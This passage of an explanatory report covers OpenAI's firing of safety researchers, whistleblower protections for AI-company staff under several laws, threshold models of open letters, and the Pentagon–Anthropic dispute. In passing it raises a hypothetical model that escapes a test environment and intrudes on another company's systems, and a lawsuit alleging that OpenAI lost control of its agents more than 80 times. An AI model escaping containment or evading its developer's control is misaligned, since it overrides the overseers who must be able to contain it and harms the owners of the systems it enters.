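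OpenAI may also have been unable to explain the firings fully in public. Describing a leaked design would confirm that it was real, and accusing a named employee could bring a lawsuit. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that such legal, ethical and practical obstacles exist. These obstacles are much weaker reasons for refusing to tell the three researchers privately, since they already knew the confidential information they had worked with. OpenAI may have refused because it expected them to publish whatever it said. Aschenbrenner, by his own account, did learn exactly which act he was fired for, and thezvi thinks he hurt the company by making this public.

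### Whether the firings silenced other staff

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid legitimate speech because they fear punishment. Dismissals can have this effect even if they were justified. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed an employee for sending a particular secret file to a competitor, others would know not to do that. Because it has not said which actions led to the three dismissals, a cautious colleague may stop doing everything the three did, including working closely with auditors and proposing safety agreements to other companies.

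Suppose the uncertainty raises Joan's estimate of her risk of dismissal from 5% to 15%. The expected cost of speaking then rises from $150,000 to $450,000, even though nobody has changed a rule or threatened her.

The direct evidence is thin so far. Korbak says his former colleagues are afraid, and he is in a position to know, but he has a stake in the dispute and the colleagues are anonymous. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the firings. They may have been afraid, but they may also have lacked the facts or believed that the company was right. Achiam, however, publicly endorsed Robinson's criticism that autumn. He is a senior figure, and a new engineer may feel less secure.

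OpenAI could measure the effect better than anyone outside. It could compare how many staff raised safety concerns by name and how many did so anonymously, before and after 1 October. A fall in the total might only mean there was less to report. If the total stayed the same but many more people reported anonymously, fear would be a more likely explanation.

Comparing OpenAI with a similar company would help to separate the effect of the firings from that of everything else that happened that autumn. Suppose that named reports fell from 40 to 25 per 1,000 staff at OpenAI, and from 40 to 35 at the other company. About 5 of OpenAI's fall of 15 might have happened anyway, leaving about 10 that the firings could explain. This could still understate the effect, because employees of other companies also read about the firings and may have become more careful.

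Outsiders have rougher measures. The researchers say 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slower pace, so far fewer signatures on a similar petition would be a warning sign, particularly if support had not fallen elsewhere. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had dropped a planned conversation with an evaluator, and why.

New restrictions will complicate any such comparison. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other outside assessors on 16 November. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantial with her, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms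 the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But an employee who wants to warn Apollo without her managers finding out has little reason to try, even if the October firings never worried her.

The public has a lot to lose if staff stop talking. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what people learn about their safety incidents. Even governments can struggle to find out more. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable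 Relief* also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

OpenAI could reassure its staff without revealing any model design. It could give the three researchers specific reasons in writing, tell employees which messaging apps they may use, and let them speak to assessors without asking first. thezvi argues that it is not enough for OpenAI to say it supports open debate, because it would say so whether or not it meant it. Staff will learn more from what happens to the next person who criticises the company in public.

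## Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies

An American company can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws make it illegal to punish people for reporting a concern, but only if the law covers both the subject of the report and the person or body that receives it. A researcher whose report does not meet both conditions has little protection.

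The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act lets government employees report a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken the law. Laws for private-sector workers usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only reports of illegality. An AI company can therefore often punish staff for warning about a danger that no law yet addresses.

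Four reports by an invented researcher show how far each law reaches. Ruth works with Joan, and her job is to assess how dangerous their company's models are. She wants to report that:

- (a) the company skipped a test that its published safety framework requires before a release;
- (b) the next model's design makes it write out less of its reasoning, which is lawful but makes the model harder to monitor;
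- (c) a model broke out of a test environment and entered another company's computers, and Ruth's company told no regulator;
- (d) the military is using a model in a classified system to choose targets.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the state's transparency rules for frontier AI or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

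That term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Ruth can safely make report (a) because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework therefore violates state law, which largely removes the difficulty of showing that it did wrong by ignoring its own principles.

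Report (b) is much harder, because Ruth would need reasonable cause to believe that weaker monitoring creates a risk of catastrophe, and her managers would answer that many other safeguards remain. For report (c), the company normally has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". But an intrusion that injures nobody may not count as one, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Report (d) faces an obstacle because SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

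Joan would have none of this protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth's job fits that description, but Joan's job is to make models cheaper to run. An engineer who comes across a dangerous test result by accident can't rely on SB 53 as the colleague who ran the test can, even though both know the same thing.

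Joan can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which is older and covers employees of any company. It protects reports to a government agency or a manager when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a state or federal law. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking one. Joan would therefore be protected if she reported the skipped test, but not if she reported a lawful release that she thinks is dangerous.

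SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company, and a good-faith belief is enough for these reports, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 53*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. Ruth's complaint should therefore reach the board even if the compliance team rejects it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised SB 53 overall but welcomed its secure channel and its requirement that companies tell staff about their rights.

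A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This burden of proof helps her challenge a pretext, because the company knows far more than she does about why it acted.

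### New York's broader rule

Joan would be better protected in New York, which Sayidali and colleagues single out as the exception to the rule that state law protects only reports of illegality. Since January 2022, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has also covered activity that an employee reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It protects former employees and independent contractors too, whatever their job. An employee who wins can get back her job and lost pay, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

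Employees must usually tell a supervisor and give the employer a chance to correct the problem before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will not act. Joan's managers have read the test results and decided to go ahead, so she could plausibly go straight to a regulator. This protection applies to every industry and does not depend on New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Illinois has covered similar dangers in its general whistleblower law since January 2025.

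### Securities law and the complaint about OpenAI

Federal securities law gives staff another way to report a company that misleads investors. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, bars anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to both private and listed companies. People who report to the SEC can also sue for double back pay if their employer retaliates, and can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

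In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC's chair that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements broke this rule. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. The agreements' non-disparagement terms also made no exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all the agreements, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make the company tell past and present staff that they were free to report.

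OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

Under this rule, saying that it had never carried out its threats, as Altman did about vested shares, would not have helped OpenAI. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle the first case of this kind over the wording of its confidentiality statements, although the SEC had found no instance of KBR stopping an employee from reporting.

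Securities law protects Ruth only if her report is about deceiving investors. If the company told shareholders that it always followed its safety framework, report (a) might qualify. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes settled SEC charges against two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI, so the SEC is willing to treat statements about AI as a securities matter. If the company has openly described a design that is harder to monitor, the SEC would have nothing to investigate.

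### Reports about military contracts

Federal law already protects staff of companies with Pentagon contracts who make some versions of report (d). Under section 4701 of title 10 of the United States Code, a defence contractor may not punish an employee for reporting evidence that she reasonably believes shows a violation of law related to the contract, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct.

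Ruth therefore has some protection if the military is using the model illegally. If the use is lawful and within the contract, she would have to argue that it endangers public safety, and it is unclear whether risks to people in a foreign war count. She may not reveal classified facts to anyone not authorised to receive them, even a member of Congress. The protection also mostly excludes work for intelligence agencies.

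The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, a bill the U.S. Senate passed on 21 May 2026, would cover cases where a contractor punishes someone because a government official told it to. This matters for AI companies that depend on the Pentagon's goodwill, because an official who dislikes a researcher's complaint could use that dependence to put pressure on her employer.

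If a company lied to get paid by the government, for example by certifying tests it had not run, an employee could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep a share of any money recovered.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this coverage to breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. Member states carry out the directive through their own laws, so the details differ between countries.

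The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, trainees, people who work for suppliers, and colleagues who help with a report. Each must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it. If she then suffers a disadvantage at work, the court presumes it was retaliation and the employer has to justify it. She also has a defence against claims that she broke a confidentiality agreement or revealed a trade secret, provided she reasonably believed the information was necessary for the report.

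In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Insiders can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A researcher in California can use it too, but European law probably would not stop an American employer from dismissing her for doing so.

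The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Ruth's report about the unreported intrusion would fall under these requirements if the incident was serious enough. A report about the skipped test would too, if skipping it meant the company had failed to assess a systemic risk.

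Report (b) might be protected even if the design change is entirely lawful, because the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Ruth might reasonably suspect that a company that makes its models harder to monitor is failing to reduce the risk of losing control of them. Her report about military use would not be protected, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

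The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. She must normally have told the authorities first and waited up to three months, or six in complicated cases, without them taking appropriate action. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that the authorities would punish her or ignore the problem.

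### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, in force since July 1999, protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include a breach of any legal obligation and a likely danger to any individual's health or safety, in Britain or abroad. The failure does not have to be an offence, whether specific to AI or not. Ruth could use the Act for her report about the harder-to-monitor model if she could explain how the model was likely to endanger somebody.

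A worker who tells her employer needs only that reasonable belief. To go to a regulator on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's area and that her information is substantially true. This makes it harder to report concerns about AI, because Britain has no general AI regulator to put on the list. The Information Commissioner could investigate misuse of personal data, for instance, but not a model that might escape its developer's control.

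The law treats disclosure to journalists as a last resort. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must usually also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or reasonably expect retaliation or a cover-up. The rules are looser for an "exceptionally serious" failure. Report (d) would not be protected if making it broke the Official Secrets Act, because a disclosure that is itself a crime does not qualify.

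A tribunal can award unlimited compensation to a worker dismissed for whistleblowing, no matter how long they have been in the job. British law also cancels any contract term so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind therefore could not use its lifetime ban on criticism to stop Andreas Kirsch from reporting a danger to a suitable recipient. But the ban may still apply to a former employee who says only that the company has chosen the wrong course, because the law protects disclosures of information, not general expressions of opinion.

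### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered a bill that would give staff throughout the United States some of the whistleblower protections that New York and Britain offer. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, backed the bill in a letter, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office.

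The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects them when they report either of two things, or conduct that they reasonably believe amounts to one:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

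Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning to OpenAI's board about foreign spies concerned something close to a typical example of the vulnerabilities the bill covers. However, the bill would not have protected him for sharing a document with outside researchers, because it covers only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. Reports to METR, Apollo Research or journalists would not be covered.

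An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury. The bill sets a general limit of six years for going to court, but she might have only 90 days to complain to the department, because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law with that deadline. As under SB 53, she would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

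If Joan won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The size of the award would depend on whether the court counted her unvested shares. Suppose she earns a salary of $400,000, has $1 million in shares vesting each year, and wins after 18 months out of work. Her lost salary is $600,000, which doubles to $1.2 million. If the court also counts the $1.5 million of shares that would have vested, the award rises to $4.2 million. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled and want the bill to mention them explicitly.

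No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first. An agreement like OpenAI's 2024 exit terms would therefore fail if a former employee challenged it, but this would do less for someone who believed the agreement and stayed silent. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and forbid companies from discouraging reports.

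In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported it still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then have majorities in both houses.

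### Whether the bill is too narrow

Gitau and colleagues support the bill, but their strongest objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The employee would have to address both whether the danger exists and whether the company's response was good enough. An employer could cite almost any response as a defence. Joan's managers, for instance, could point out that they read her test results and gave reasons for going ahead.

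This problem is somewhat smaller than it looks, because under the bill Joan would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But she would have to decide whether to risk her job before any court had explained what "appropriately" means.

Even without those words, she would have to show that she reasonably believed there was a "substantial and specific" danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a case about a police chief who warned that there were too few patrols, the federal appeals court that hears such cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Joan's warning concerns attacks on water plants that could begin within weeks. Ruth's warning about a design that is harder to monitor is weaker on likelihood and timing, because the harm depends on what a later model does.

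The bill also leaves out people who work for outside evaluators. A METR researcher who discovers that a company has misreported its test results would not be covered, because the company does not employ or pay her. Whistleblowers have lost cases over such limits before. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

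Their other proposals include:

- protecting reports about violations of state AI laws, since the states have legislated faster than Congress;
- protecting staff who refuse an order that they reasonably believe is illegal;
- forbidding employers to retaliate through a worker's visa;
- protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious;
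- presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise;
- fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

A company has reason to worry about a law that protects staff who give its designs to outsiders. The bill limits the risk by naming only official recipients, not competitors. But those recipients include every member of Congress, and members have constitutional immunity for what they say there. A member could use that immunity to make a model design public, as Senator Mike Gravel used it in 1971 to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the public record.

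Existing law resolves only part of this conflict. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Ruth would have that immunity if she revealed technical details to show that the company had broken the law, but perhaps not if she revealed them to warn about a lawful design. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so her employer could argue that it does not cover her warning. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

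Any law that protects reports based on reasonable belief will protect some mistaken ones, since a reasonable person can be wrong. Mistaken reports may take up investigators' time, delay a useful product or damage a colleague's reputation. Some employees might also abuse the 90-day presumption by filing a report when they expect to be dismissed for poor work.

When many insiders have the same information, a mistaken report is more likely because only one of them has to misjudge it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A regulator can check a report and drop it, but nobody can withdraw a document from the internet. This is a good reason to protect reports to officials generously and to set stricter conditions for going to the press, as British and EU law do. This approach works only if the officials have enough technical staff to tell whether a reported danger is real.

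### Ruth's four reports compared

The table assumes that Ruth works in the place whose law applies and has reasonable grounds for what she reports. The California row combines SB 53 with the state's general whistleblower law.

| Law | (a) Broken safety framework | (b) Harder-to-monitor design | (c) Unreported incident | (d) Classified military use | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
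| California | Yes | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the incident or the silence broke a law | Very unlikely | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate; other agencies for illegality |
| New York | Yes, if it broke a law or created a substantial danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Same test as (a) | No right to reveal classified facts | A supervisor, then usually a public body |
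| US securities law | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | Very unlikely | The SEC |
| US defence contracting law | Only if connected with the contract | Only if connected with the contract | Only if connected with the contract | Yes, for illegality, abuse or substantial danger | Cleared officials, inspectors general or members of Congress; responsible managers |
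| European Union | Yes, if it may breach the AI Act | Only if it may breach or defeat the purpose of the AI Act | Yes, if the AI Act required a report | No | The company, the AI Office, national authorities; the public as a last resort |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if it broke a legal duty or endangered someone | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone | Same test as (a) | Not if the disclosure is a crime | The employer, a suitable listed regulator; the press on stricter conditions |
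| Proposed federal bill | Only if it broke federal law or left a serious danger without an appropriate response | Only if the company failed to respond appropriately to a serious danger | Same test as (a), or if it exposed a security lapse | Only through lawful channels | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, responsible people at the company |

None of the American laws in the table would protect Ruth if she took any of these reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator. An evaluator may understand report (b) better than any official would, but her protection for telling one depends on what her company has promised.

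### Whether Congress could displace state protections

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replying that "an executive order can't block states". Congress, however, can pass a law that preempts, or overrides, state law.

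Two members of the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models, but not general consumer protection, privacy or civil rights laws. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

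SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers, so a court could well decide that they fall with the rest of the law. The general labour laws of California and New York are more likely to survive because they apply to every employer. But California's general law protects reports of illegality, and without SB 53, a company that broke its own safety framework might no longer be breaking any state law. Ruth could then lose her protection for report (a) even if the labour code had not changed. She would regain it if the federal replacement also required companies to follow their frameworks, because California also protects reports of federal violations.

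The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, but its sponsors have since split it into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, has been before a House committee since July. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking it in November so that it would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. That test would be hard to apply to whistleblowers if Congress also adopted Grassley's protections, because his bill covers more people and does not require a catastrophe, while SB 53 gives staff an anonymous channel and monthly updates that his bill lacks. Congress could avoid this problem by stating that staff keep any stronger rights their state gives them.

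## Open letters and how they bring out hidden disagreement

Whistleblower laws do little for a researcher who thinks her company has chosen the wrong policy but has no wrongdoing to report. Many of her colleagues may silently agree with her, and an open letter is one way for them to find each other.

### Why staff hide their opinions

Suppose Joan's managers meet the 20 people who have seen the test results and ask each in turn whether they are happy with the release. Twelve of them think it is dangerous. The first to answer doesn't want to seem difficult, so she says she is happy, and the rest say the same. The managers conclude that the whole team supports the release, and each of the 12 leaves thinking that almost nobody else is worried.

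Preference falsification is when people publicly state a view other than the one they privately hold, because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977 the CIA concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, but he went into exile 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. People who disliked the Shah had hidden it while the opposition looked weak, so nobody knew how many of them there were.

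In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs her reputation against her integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow as the side gets bigger. Misrepresenting her views causes her psychological discomfort, which increases with the distance between her public and private positions. She ignores her own effect on the outcome because one person among so many will hardly change it.

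A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work in a company. Let *S* be the share of staff who publicly oppose a policy. Let *x* be the strength of one employee's private opposition, from 0 for complete support to 1 for complete opposition. Her reputation is worth up to 10 points to her and her integrity up to 6. She will oppose the policy publicly if

10*S* + 6*x* > 10(1 − *S*) + 6(1 − *x*),

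which simplifies to *S* > 0.8 − 0.6*x*. An employee who is completely opposed will speak once more than 20% of her colleagues have spoken. One who is only slightly opposed (*x* = 0.6) will wait for 44%. If everyone at the company were completely opposed, they would all be waiting for the first 20%, and the policy would appear to have unanimous support.

The pressure would also make an employee who mildly supports the policy (*x* = 0.4) oppose it publicly once more than 56% of her colleagues did.

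### Granovetter's threshold model

A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will act too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

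Granovetter then raised one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins in. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

His general rule is that the number taking part in each round equals the number of people whose thresholds the previous round has met. If *r*(*t*) is the share taking part at time *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share of people with thresholds of *r* or less, then

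*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

Participation stops growing when *r* = *F*(*r*). In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1 or less.

Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they were easier to punish. An AI researcher whose visa depends on her employer might wait for hundreds of signatures on a letter before adding hers, even if she strongly agreed with it.

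The size of a protest is therefore a poor guide to private opinion. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an extreme comparison. If 100 people all have a threshold of 1, they are very keen to act, but nobody does because nobody will go first. The members of Granovetter's first crowd are much less keen, with an average threshold of 49.5, yet all of them join.

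Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko also simulated crowds whose members sometimes joined too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because a small gap in the thresholds no longer stopped everyone with a higher threshold from joining. One missing person is therefore less likely to keep a company full of unhappy researchers silent than Granovetter's example suggests.

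### Common knowledge

If a company emailed each employee privately to say that 60% of staff opposed a policy, each employee would know the figure but not whether her colleagues had received the same email, so she might still expect them to keep quiet. If the chief executive announced the figure at a meeting of all staff, they would all know that their colleagues had heard it too. The political scientist Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argued that people need this common knowledge to coordinate when each wants to take part only if others do.

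Chwe has cited an experiment that tested whether a soap opera could change attitudes to violence against women. People who listened to it alone at home did not change their attitudes significantly. The same programme had an effect when people heard it over a village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, according to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University. The experiment concerned attitudes, not protest, but it suggests that people respond differently to a message when they know their neighbours have heard it.

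An open letter with a public list of signatures shows employees how many of their colleagues object. Each employee who reads it also knows that the other readers have learned this.

### How organisers can lower thresholds

Organisers can let people sign anonymously, which removes much of the risk to their reputations. If an anonymous signature in the invented company above puts only 2 points of reputation at risk instead of 10, the condition for signing becomes *S* > 2 − 3*x*.

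| Private view of the policy | Share of colleagues needed to sign by name | Share needed to sign anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed (*x* = 1) | 20% | None |
| Fairly opposed (*x* = 0.75) | 35% | None |
| Slightly opposed (*x* = 0.6) | 44% | 20% |
| Undecided (*x* = 0.5) | 50% | 50% |
| Mildly in favour (*x* = 0.4) | 56% | 80% |

When signatures are anonymous, opponents who were afraid to sign do so, and people who privately support the policy are less likely to sign just to please their colleagues. An anonymous count should therefore be closer to real opinion than a list of names.

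Readers also need to believe that the anonymous signatories exist. If anyone could sign, the company could dismiss the letter as the work of outsiders, and a nervous employee couldn't tell from the count how many colleagues had signed. Organisers can solve this by checking that each signatory works at the company and publishing only the total. Staff then have to trust the organisers with their names, which is easier if the organisers work elsewhere. Even with these checks, a junior engineer who would sign if her team leader did can't tell whether he is one of the anonymous signatories.

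Organisers can also promise not to publish the letter until a set number of people have signed. Suppose they set the minimum at three in Granovetter's second crowd. The person with threshold 0 signs, and so do both people with threshold 2, because each knows that the letter will be published only if at least two others sign. The letter comes out with three names, which satisfies the person with threshold 3, and all 100 eventually sign. A higher minimum protects signatories more but makes the letter less likely to be published. If the organisers waited for 50 signatures and only 40 people were willing to sign on those terms, nobody outside would learn about the 40.

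### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

Staff at Google and OpenAI used some of these methods in 2026, during a dispute that began at their rival Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the US defence department started using its Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

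Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during a military operation. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of the technology, while Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on those two uses even where they were legal.

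By late February 2026 Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would keep its products out of military contracts. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI over classified work, and xAI had already agreed to it.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By 26 February, Google and OpenAI employees were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that signatories were current employees and let them stay anonymous.

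The letter describes a problem of missing knowledge much like the one Chwe studied. It accuses the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The letter's stated aim was to create "shared understanding and solidarity", as reproduced by the blogger Manton Reece (2026).

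Axios counted the signatures on the afternoon of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gave a higher figure the next day and reported that about half the signatories had withheld their names. A blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), gives the count for 28 February, and Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) gives the count for 10 March.

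| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| 27 February | Almost 400 | The rest | More than 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | No separate figure | No separate figure | Nearly 900 |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost 1,000.

The number of signatures more than tripled in about two days. This fits Granovetter's model, in which early signatures persuade others to join, but it would also happen if everyone had been willing to sign from the start and heard about the letter at different times. The organisers could distinguish these explanations by asking late signers whether they had seen the letter earlier and waited.

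The signatories were a small share of each company's staff. Google's parent, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, so the 573 signatories on 28 February were about 0.3% of its staff. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so its 93 signatories were roughly 1% or a little more. Most Alphabet employees do not build AI models, and the share among those who do must have been higher. Staff who didn't sign did not necessarily support the Pentagon, since they included people who hadn't heard of the letter, didn't care or were afraid to sign.

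More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking Google to adopt the same two limits for its Gemini models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* notes that Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. The employees had chosen a sympathetic reader with much more influence than they had. Kuran's model accounts for such differences in influence by giving some people's public views more weight than others'.

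### OpenAI's agreement and the March court brief

On 27 February Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic and was working on a Pentagon contract that would include them, The Decoder reports. OpenAI made its own deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

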